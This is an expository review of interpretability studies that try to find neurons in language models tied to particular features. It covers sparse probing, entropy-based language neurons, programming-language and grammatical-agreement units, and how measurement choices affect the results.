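F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high, but a low F1 doesn't show which of them is low. Suppose a text contains 100 French tokens. One neuron fires on all of them and on 100 Italian tokens, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. Another fires only on the 50 French tokens that are nouns, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Both have an F1 of 0.67, which doesn't show that the first neuron responds to something broader than French and the second to something narrower.

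Choosing the neurons is the difficult part. A layer of the smallest model in the study has 2,048 neurons, which can form about 1.4 billion sets of three. Trying them all is impractical, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest is the mean difference, which ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation when the feature is present and when it is absent. An "optimal" search uses a more elaborate algorithm that can prove it has found the best set. The table gives F1 scores averaged over models and features, using the best layer in each case.

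| How the neurons are chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For choosing a single neuron, the mean difference works as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. For choosing eight, more elaborate methods do only slightly better. Eight neurons chosen at random also do surprisingly well, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about a typical feature.

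This design largely answers the objection that a good probe can hide a poor ranking. Gurnee and colleagues train the same kind of classifier on the neurons each method chooses, so a difference in score must come from the choice of neurons. A one-neuron probe also has just one weight and one constant, so it can hardly memorise words. The optimal search does not guarantee the best choice among all neurons, because it considered only the 50 with the largest mean difference. It also often reached its one-minute time limit before it could prove that its choice was optimal.

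Gurnee and colleagues point out that a sparse probe can miss important neurons because they duplicate ones it has already selected. The search for hallucination neurons has the same weakness. Cavus and colleagues first trained their hallucination probe with a penalty on using many neurons. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons originally selected were still at the top of the ranking, and on one of three datasets none were.

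### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven models from the Pythia family, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. They probed for over 100 features in ten collections:

- the natural language of a passage
- the programming language of a file
- the source of a document, such as Wikipedia or the US patent office
- parts of speech
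- grammatical relations between words
- word forms, such as tense and number
- spelling features, such as capital letters
- compound words
- parts of scientific papers, such as titles and formulas
- facts about people, such as their occupation

The clearest successes were context neurons, which stay active across one kind of text. To find a neuron for French, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over each passage in a set of parliamentary proceedings in nine languages. Because averaging hides differences between tokens, they then recorded the chosen neuron's activation at every token. It was active on French text generally, not only on one class of words.

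Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron for the programming language Go in the model with 1 billion parameters. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron fires on "return" only when the surrounding code is Go. They suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish uses of the same token in different contexts. In the largest model, they found a neuron for documents from the US patent office.

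Even these neurons do not match their labels exactly. Many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments, which are written in ordinary prose. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not in French. The French passages all came from parliamentary proceedings, so the probe may have partly detected their style or subject matter. Gurnee and colleagues believe the neurons respond to a single feature but say proving it is extremely difficult, because it requires defining "French" precisely and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions.

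The passages contained no instructions, so the experiments can't show whether the neurons would behave differently if a prompt asked for a translation or a summary. Another way to find language neurons is to count how often each neuron fires on each language, without training a probe.

### Whether the model uses these neurons

To test whether the models use their context neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token. Predictions got worse on the relevant kind of text and barely changed on other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

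The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. With only two measurements, that could be a coincidence, but a larger model may well have more neurons that carry similar information. Either way, the small model's result is good evidence that it uses its French neuron, whereas the large model's neuron contributes only a little by itself.

There was less evidence that models use the neurons that mark facts about people. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose activations on a surname predicted the person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. But when they prompted the models for those facts, with a few worked examples, ablating the neurons one by one had very little effect on the answers. Either the model had already computed the fact in an earlier layer and the neuron only responded to it, or other neurons compensated for the loss.

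This part of the study comes closest to the experiments on skill neurons. A neuron that predicts a person's occupation also predicts the right answer when a prompt asks for it, so by Wang and colleagues' definition it could count as a skill neuron for that task. Yet the model could answer without it. Sparse probing therefore only partly meets the objection that encoded information may go unused, because it finds candidate neurons quickly but a further experiment is needed to show whether the model depends on them. For the fact neurons, that experiment gave little sign that the model did.

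One can also estimate which tokens a neuron makes more likely by comparing its output weights with the weights that turn the final hidden state into token probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Most of the tokens these neurons promoted began with a capital letter, as expected at the start of the next sentence. The lowercase exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

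### Neurons that fit a label badly

Some neurons matched grammatical properties imperfectly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, like "written" in "a letter written in haste". A probe for verbs found a neuron with the opposite problem. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles.

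Both neurons respond to something grammatical, but neither matches a standard grammatical category, so the labels "passive neuron" and "verb neuron" would be wrong. Comparing sentences that differ in only one point of grammar is a more direct way to study such neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for names of people who played particular sports and found a neuron for each sport. When they averaged each neuron's activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about the sport, not just athletes' names, and that the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

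A neuron that responds to a sport in general could also appear to be a skill neuron on Wang and colleagues' task of classifying news as sports or business. Gurnee and colleagues found their neurons without giving the model a task.

Compound words were the hardest case. The study used 21, including "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. For each compound, the data had 2,000 passages ending with the full phrase, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word came before the second. Many single neurons distinguished the full phrase from the other word pairs almost perfectly.

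On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. In the smallest model, a neuron that responded to "prime factors" also fired on part of "International Covenant". Looking at the text that activated it most would not have revealed this, because 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a search of 10 billion tokens were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

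A few such neurons can nevertheless identify a phrase together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 3 on "social security", and one of them also reaches 6 on an unrelated phrase that the other two don't respond to. That neuron alone would point to the wrong phrase, but the three activations sum to 9 for "social security" and only 6 for the other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of superposition in which three neurons in one layer worked this way. The neurons' summed activation separated "social security" from nearly every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

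A probe may need several neurons even without superposition, though. A model might recognise a living female footballer with one neuron for being alive, another for being female and a third for football. Each neuron would have a clear meaning, but none would predict the combined label well on its own. For some features, no small set of neurons is enough. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons and reached 90%. They suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

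### High scores on rare features

The compound-word neurons scored well because the test data left out most of the phrases that activate them. Rare features can cause the same problem even if the comparison text is a fair sample of everything else.

Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens in paper titles and on 0.1% of all other tokens. In a balanced test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it fires on 950 title tokens and 1 other token. Its precision is 950/951, or 0.999, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is 0.97, so on this test set it looks like a title neuron.

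In ordinary text, however, perhaps only 1 token in 1,000 belongs to a title. A million tokens would then include 1,000 title tokens and 999,000 others, and the neuron would fire on 950 of the title tokens and 999 of the others. Its recall would still be 0.95, but the rarity of titles would lower its precision to 0.49 and its F1 to 0.64.

Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron like this. It had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so "heading" is a better label than "title". The F1 score would have been just as high if the remaining activations had been on dozens of unrelated things.

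The predictivity of skill neurons has the same limitation. A neuron that separates favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones 91.6% of the time might be equally active on legal contracts or recipes, and a test using only film reviews cannot detect that activity.

### Larger and newer models

Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to apply to larger models, but the details changed with size even within the Pythia family. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to identify programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech and compound words, the number hardly changed. They suggest that a larger model has room to give neurons to rarer features but can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python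 code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model.

Researchers still use sparse probing, often to compare neurons with units trained to be easier to interpret. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks units by a version of the mean difference and picks the one or five that best identify each of 113 features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons directly in newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, including one with 8 billion parameters. They compared neurons with transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a feed-forward layer that usually have many more units, only a few of them active at a time. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, because neurons in these models are gated, and kept only the strongest activations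 in each layer. In all eight comparisons, sparse probes on neurons did at least as well as probes on transcoder units.

The exceptions were tasks from the 2023 study that involved recognising two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore tested 1,500 phrases from web pages. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning the probe scored an example with the phrase higher than one without it in 98.8% of comparisons. But the text on which each chosen neuron was most active contained the phrase close to 0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for transcoder units.

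The arithmetic is similar to that for the title neuron. With an AUC of 0.988, other text outscores the phrase in 1.2% of comparisons. If the same rate held in ordinary text, about 12,000 of every million other tokens would outscore a typical occurrence of the phrase. A probe can therefore be almost always right on its test data even when the neuron responds most strongly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a high probing score does not establish that a unit represents the feature, so their favourable results on the other tasks can't establish it either.

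They also measured how recognisable the text that activates each unit is. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder units. When they sampled from the full range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and a much less clear one otherwise, so its label may depend on the activation threshold used.

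Phrase neurons were more common in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the chosen neuron activated most strongly on the right phrase 20.1% of the time. This model divides its feed-forward layers into many small networks and has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 21,504 in Gemma 3 27B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the extra neurons let it represent more specific features. That fits the pattern in the Pythia models, but the two Gemma models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the extra neurons.

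## Neurons selected by how often they fire on each language

One way to find neurons for particular languages is to run a model on text in each language and count how often each neuron fires. This is simpler than training probes, which takes labelled text and a training run for every feature. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) turned the firing counts into a score called language activation probability entropy, which many later studies have adopted or tried to improve.

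### From firing rates to a score

For one neuron and L languages, the calculation has three steps:

p(k) = share of tokens in language k on which the neuron's activation is above zero

q(k) = p(k) / (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(L))

entropy = −[q(1) ln q(1) + q(2) ln q(2) + … + q(L) ln q(L)]

The entropy is low if the neuron fires mostly on one language and high if it fires equally often on all of them. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of four other languages. The rates add up to 0.34, so q is 0.882 for French and 0.029 for each of the others. French contributes 0.110 nats and the other four together contribute 0.415, for a total of about 0.53. A neuron that fired equally often on all five languages would have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

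Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. But dividing by the total discards the overall firing rate, so a neuron that fired on only 0.3% of French tokens and 0.01% of tokens in each other language would also score 0.53. They therefore require a neuron to fire on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which is 51.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The neuron above would fail, but one that fired on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language would pass with the same entropy.

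The threshold largely determines what kind of neuron the method can find. A neuron that responds only to French negation could never fire on half of all French tokens, so the method would miss it. The neurons it selects must be active across most of a text, like the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with probes.

### What happens without them

Tang and colleagues measured firing rates on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each language except English, which had 836. A neuron counts towards every language on which it passes the threshold, and the seven totals add up to 34,527, or about one and a half languages per neuron.

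When they set one language's neurons to zero, the model became worse at predicting text mainly in that language. They also had the 70B model answer open-ended questions, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10:

| Language of the questions | No ablation | Random neurons ablated | Its own neurons ablated | Lowest score with another language's neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
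| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Ablating a language's own neurons always did the most damage, and ablating random neurons did little, so the selection finds neurons that the model uses. But these neurons are not very specific to one language. As the last column shows, removing the Spanish neurons hurt French answers almost as much as removing the French neurons did.

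In one sample answer, with the neurons for Simplified Chinese set to zero, the model still described standing on the summit of Everest, as the question required, but in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The neurons seem to have mattered more for the language and script of the answer than for its content.

Language-specific neurons are concentrated near the beginning and end of the model. The second of the 80 layers has about 7,000 and the last four have over 1,000 each, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues infer that the early layers convert each language into a common representation and the late layers convert that representation back into words.

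### Why English seems to have so few

Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates LLaMA-2's training data. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence for another explanation, that the entropy score misses English neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score selected 61 neurons for English. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages on other languages raised the model's loss on English by only 0.004 nats per token.

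The 2026 paper instead compares each neuron's full range of activations on every pair of languages, and selects the neuron if its activations on one language barely overlap with those on the rest. This rule selected 188 English neurons, and replacing their activations with the averages for other languages raised the English loss by 1.47. About 70% of these neurons had a negative average activation on English, so counting values above zero would miss many of them.

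Setting the same 188 neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011. Their activations on English are already close to zero, so this hardly changes them. To check whether the larger effect came only from moving the activations a long way, the paper moved the activations of random neurons by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by an average of 0.013 over the seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

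The entropy score has a further weakness in gated models, where a neuron's contribution is the product of two readings. Tang and colleagues count how often the gate reading alone is positive. In Llama 3.1 8B that happens about 25% of the time, with large differences between languages, but the product is positive about 50% of the time in every language. The entropy of the product is therefore close to its maximum for nearly every neuron and is little help in identifying which language a neuron responds to most. Disabling the neurons selected this way damaged their own language only about 4 times as much as others, compared with 23 times for those selected by the gate.

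Training these neurons also shows little sign of helping a model learn a language. *Language Unalignability* (2026) adapted nine models to translate Yami, an Austronesian language with few written resources. In one condition, the only feed-forward neurons that training could change were those selected by the entropy score. In another, they were an equally large random set. The difference was 0.29 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. However, training could also change attention freely in both conditions, and this may account for most of the adaptation.

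### Language or script

A neuron that fires on Hindi could be responding to the language or to its usual script, Devanagari. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated the two by converting sentences into Latin letters and selecting neurons again with the entropy score. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard overlap between the neurons selected for the original and Latin versions was usually below 0.3. The Latin versions also shared almost no neurons with English.

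Shuffling the words within each sentence made much less difference, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap was often above 0.7. Both experiments select the neurons afresh, so instability in the method alone does not explain the low overlap after changing the script. These neurons evidently depend more on the written form of words than on grammar. Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar spellings, since automatic conversion produces ones that people rarely use. But Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the converted text better.

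Shared characters would also explain why Chinese and Japanese are hard to separate. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for these two languages overlapped. In the 2026 study of full activation ranges, only 27 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were specific to Chinese, and replacing their activations had almost no effect. Doing the same to 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

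Differences in subject matter can also be mistaken for differences in language. Japanese Wikipedia contains more text about Japan than French Wikipedia does, so telling a language neuron from a culture neuron requires texts that vary language and culture independently.

### Programming languages

Programming languages are harder to tell apart than most natural languages because they share keywords such as "if", "for" and "return". In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy score to 11 programming languages and English, using Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. They chose the same number of neurons for each language, about 400 in the main test.

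Most of the selected neurons were in the lowest five layers, with a smaller group about two-thirds of the way up. Neurons exclusive to a single programming language were mainly in the top three layers, where the model finalizes its prediction of the next token. This makes sense if the lower layers process constructs that many languages share and the top layers determine the exact keyword or symbol.

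In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a language's neurons usually harmed the model's performance on that language more than on others. For C# and Java, the difference was much less clear, so Kargaran and colleagues could not isolate neurons specific to those languages, even though the score produced a list. They connect this to alignment, which they measured by checking whether a program's hidden states were closer to those of its translation than to those of any other program. C# was the best aligned overall, with Java close behind. If the model represents a C# loop and a Java loop in nearly the same way, few neurons will fire on only one of them.

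That explanation is plausible but rests on few cases. The separation was also poor for HTML, which was not among the languages whose alignment Kargaran and colleagues measured. In CodeLlama, ablating the neurons for programming languages had little effect, and ablating more than 12,500 sometimes harmed performance on other languages more than on the target. They suspect that the model shares neurons more widely because its training concentrated on code.

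English was the only language with clearly separate neurons in CodeLlama, although it is the hardest natural language to isolate. A neuron's entropy depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that fires on all prose has high entropy when English is compared with French and Spanish, but it has low entropy and looks like an English neuron when the other languages are Java and Python.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

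Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, ablated entropy-selected neurons and tested whether the model could still write working programs. They used the same problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all its tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the Java neurons slightly improved the Java score, and ablating the JavaScript neurons improved the JavaScript score.

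They then selected neurons by a different score:

score(n, language) = average of |activation of n| × |gradient of the loss with respect to that activation|

The product of a neuron's activation and gradient roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.005, while one with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.1. The second neuron matters more to the prediction even though it fires less strongly. A neuron counts as specific only if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second-highest. Yin and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include some units in the attention layers.

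The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in each language after that language's neurons were ablated. The random sets are the same size as the gradient-selected ones.

| Language | No ablation | Selected by entropy | Selected by gradient score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 45.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 49.4 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 46.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
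| Go | 34.8 | 33.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The Go result is the most striking, because it required ablating only 315 of about 1.5 million units and left Python almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Other sets were less specific. Ablating the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the larger model in the study, the same ablation barely affected JavaScript but reduced Python only to 43.9%, compared with 54.9% for a random set. The scores are also noisy, so small differences in the table mean little. Ablating a random set of 315 units raised Llama's Java score by more than four points.

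Yin and colleagues conclude that firing rates are not enough to identify these neurons. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which selects neurons by estimating the effect of ablation and is then tested by ablation. Still, the test was reasonable and the entropy-selected neurons failed it, even though Kargaran and colleagues had found effects for several languages in the same model. The difference may come from the measures used, since Kargaran and colleagues measured how well the model predicted existing code, and a slightly worse prediction does not necessarily break a program.

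### The August 2026 audit

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used a similar gradient score to find neurons for Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The Chinese and English sentences were translations of each other, so they had the same subject matter. In one example, setting Llama 3.1 8B's top Chinese-selective neurons to zero raised the loss by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one.

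A rise of 10.7 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000, compared with 1.6 for the English sentence. This example is unusually favourable. Wu and colleagues define selectivity as the extra damage to the target language compared with the other one. Of the 17 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest Chinese selectivity, at 9.8, and Qwen3-14B had the lowest, at 1.0.

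Chinese selectivity was statistically significant in all 17 models, but English selectivity was significant in only five. In Llama 3.1 70B, ablating the neurons identified as English damaged Chinese more than English. Wu and colleagues also added the two selectivities, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large positive effect for Chinese can outweigh a negative one for English.

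The contrast between the languages depended on how the neurons were ranked. When they were ranked by the difference in activation instead of the gradient score, Chinese and English were each significant in seven of nine models. Near-zero activations could explain some of the contrast. If English neurons often have activations close to zero, as the study of full activation ranges found, their gradient scores will be low and setting them to zero will have little effect. The estimates are also less certain than they might seem from the number of models, because there were only 12 test sentences per language.

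The audit found that measurement choices also produced part of the apparent findings in other research on what models represent. One experiment added a direction for a concept, such as Paris, to the hidden state to make the model more likely to mention that concept. This seemed to work better in larger models, but the same raw direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's size across models. The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength. Another experiment ranked neurons by their linear correlation with a number, which found only those whose activation rose or fell steadily. A method that allowed for curves also found neurons that responded most to intermediate numbers.

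The evidence supports only the fairly modest claim that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than another. Which neurons these are, and which language appears to have them, depends on the method.

### A language is not a task

These experiments show that neurons are selective for a kind of text, but not that they are selective for a task, because most of the experiments change the language and keep the task the same. Tang and colleagues measured firing rates while the model read text, as did Kargaran and colleagues. Yin and colleagues used only code generation, so their results don't show whether their Go neurons matter when a model explains a Go program in English.

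The 2026 study of full activation ranges is a partial exception, since it tested the same language neurons on two tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, disrupting a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.9 percentage points on reading comprehension and 9.4 on school mathematics. In other languages, accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less on average. The effect was specific to the language on both tasks, as one would expect from neurons that respond to text. But the study selected the neurons by language, so it could not have found any specific to mathematics.

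Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, came closer to varying both task and language. They gave models three tasks in ten languages: judging whether one sentence follows from another, naming capital cities, and answering questions from information in the prompt. For each example, they recorded which neurons were active at the last token in all the translations, in some, in only one, or in none. In BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, the capital-city task had more neurons that were active in only some languages, while the other two tasks had more that were active in all ten.

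This apparent effect of the task could also come from differences in the texts or in where the prompts ended. The prompts about capitals stopped just before the answer, while those about sentence pairs ended with a list of possible answers. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all examples of even one task, so a label based on a single token is not a stable property of a neuron. In the sentence-pair task, ablating the neurons active in every language reduced German accuracy from 41.8% to 3.5%, while ablating those active in only one language reduced it to 41.7%.

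Language neurons might directly track one part of a task, the language the answer should be in. This can't be tested on ordinary text, where the model reads and predicts the same language, but in conversation the two can differ. LLaMA-2 70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time, and Tang and colleagues increased this to 99% by raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons. These neurons clearly influence the output language as a group, though no single neuron sets it. Testing whether they also respond to an instruction would require measuring their activations on English prompts that ask for an answer in Indonesian, before the model starts to answer.

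## Comparing sentences that differ in one point of grammar

Neurons for a point of grammar are as hard to isolate in ordinary text as neurons for a language. For example, sentences with plural subjects tend to contain more nouns ending in "s" and more words like "many" and "these", so a neuron that responds to those words will look like a neuron for plurals. Minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one point of grammar, avoid most of this problem.

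### What a minimal pair isolates

"The key is" and "the keys are" are both correct and differ only in number, so a neuron whose activation changes between them may track number. "The keys are" and "the keys is" have the same subject, but the second contains an error, so a neuron whose activation changes between these two may respond to the error.

Comparing singular sentences with plural ones finds different neurons than comparing correct sentences with incorrect ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at "are" and 0 at "is". It separates "the key is" from "the keys are" perfectly. But if half of the correct sentences and half of the incorrect ones contain "is", and the rest contain "are", the neuron's average activation is 0.5 on both sets, so comparing the averages will not find it.

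Even the sentences in a minimal pair can differ in more than the intended point of grammar. "Keys" ends in "s" and "key" does not, so a neuron that responds to a final "s" looks like one that responds to grammatical number unless the test includes plurals like "children". Adding a second noun also helps show which noun a neuron tracks. In "the key to the cabinets is", the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural, so a neuron that tracks the subject's number behaves differently from one that tracks the number of the latest noun.

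Many recent studies take their pairs from *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of 67 English datasets, each with 1,000 pairs like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Linguists wrote templates for the sentences and a program filled them in. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the generated sentences are often implausible and have little variety in structure. A neuron could therefore respond to a quirk of one template.

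### Number units in an older kind of network

This method began with the LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and stores information in memory cells. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers and 1,300 units, which are memory cells rather than feed-forward neurons. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

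Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash means that ablation lowered it by less than 10 points.

| Start of the sentence | No ablation | Unit 988 ablated | Unit 776 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

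Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones, mainly when another noun comes between subject and verb. Each cell updates its memory as follows:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value

Suppose the plural unit's memory is −1 after "the boys". If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 at "car", the memory stays at −1, but if those gate values were swapped, the value for "car" would replace it. Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and found roughly the first pattern, which preserves the subject's number until the verb.

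A third unit, 1150, appears to control this. The researchers found it by predicting how many phrases were still incomplete at each word, using sentences in which that number did not simply rise with the word's position and controlling for word frequency. The unit's activity stays high from the subject to the main verb, even with another verb in between, and then drops. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

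Ten other units encode whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, whatever its role, so they switch from singular to plural at "cars" in "the boy near the cars". Ablating them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, where the most recent noun before the verb is the subject, significantly more than ablating random sets of the same size. A test that used only sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs could not have distinguished these ten units from units that track the subject's number.

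### Agreement units in multilingual transformers

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for similar units in transformers, including multilingual BERT and XGLM, a model that predicts text from left to right. The counts they give for "neurons" match the number of hidden-state dimensions, such as 9,984 for BERT. They did not set these units to zero. They replaced one unit's activation with its value on the same prompt with a subject of the opposite number, and measured the effect:

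y = probability of the wrong verb form / probability of the right verb form

effect = (y after the change / y before it) − 1

For example, after "The doctor near the cars", a model might give "observe" a probability of 0.02 and "observes" 0.08, so y is 0.25. The researchers then give one unit the activation it has after "The doctors near the cars". If the probabilities become 0.03 and 0.06, y rises to 0.5 and the effect is 1. A positive effect means the unit helps make the verb match the subject.

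The 30 units with the largest effects overlapped considerably between sentence structures in English. To check whether these units were just tracking familiar word combinations, Mueller and colleagues repeated the search with pairs like "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and with typical descriptions such as a red apple. They found almost entirely different units. The original units therefore don't respond to common or plausible word sequences in general, but they may respond to plural endings, which change along with the subject's number.

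The search also found that the pattern across the layers differed depending on whether the subject and verb were adjacent or separated, much as in the LSTM. XGLM shared some agreement units between languages and multilingual BERT shared hardly any, although all the languages tested except Finnish (English, French, German and Dutch) are closely related.

In multilingual BERT, changing the most effective set of units could raise y several hundredfold, while changing all the units together had almost no effect. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to many other units that have weak effects in the opposite direction. A search can therefore find agreement units even in a model whose answers show little sign of agreement.

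### One set of units for several kinds of agreement

In the largest of the recent studies, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether different grammatical rules depend on the same units, which are again hidden-state dimensions. They compared correct and incorrect sentences from all 67 BLiMP datasets in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each dataset, they kept the 1% of units whose activations at the last token differed most between correct and incorrect sentences, or 675 to 1,310 units depending on the model.

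The comparison used only the absolute values of activations, so a unit whose activation is 2 on correct sentences and −2 on incorrect ones would not stand out, even though it separates the two perfectly.

The selection was stable, since two halves of the same dataset produced sets that shared 63% to 95% of their units. When the researchers took only correct sentences and labelled half of them "incorrect" at random, the overlap was 1.03%, about the level expected by chance. The units found with BLiMP also overlapped significantly with those found using three other collections of sentence pairs, so the selection does not depend entirely on BLiMP's templates.

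The evidence that the models need these units is less consistent. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Most of that average comes from Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy fell by 20.91 points, and Mistral 7B, where it fell by 12.72. Accuracy in the other five models fell by an average of 3.9 points, including a drop of only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B.

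The advantage over random units also shrank, to 15.17 points against 12.72, when the researchers ablated 5% of units. It was similarly small, 7.88 against 5.82, when they replaced activations with an average instead of zero. But they used one average for the whole model rather than one for each unit, which may have pushed some units to values they rarely take.

The main finding is which datasets share units. For each pair of datasets, the table gives the percentage of units found with one that are also found with the other, averaged over models.

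| Sets compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| Two datasets on determiners and nouns ("this key", "these keys") | 68.9 |
| Two datasets on subjects and verbs | 40.3 |
| Two datasets on pronouns such as "themselves" | 23.1 |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15.3 to 23.2 |
| Agreement and a swapped noun or verb | 13.3 |
| Agreement and other grammatical rules | 5.7 to 8.2 |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, while most other grammatical rules rely on their own units. No unit appeared in the sets for all 67 datasets.

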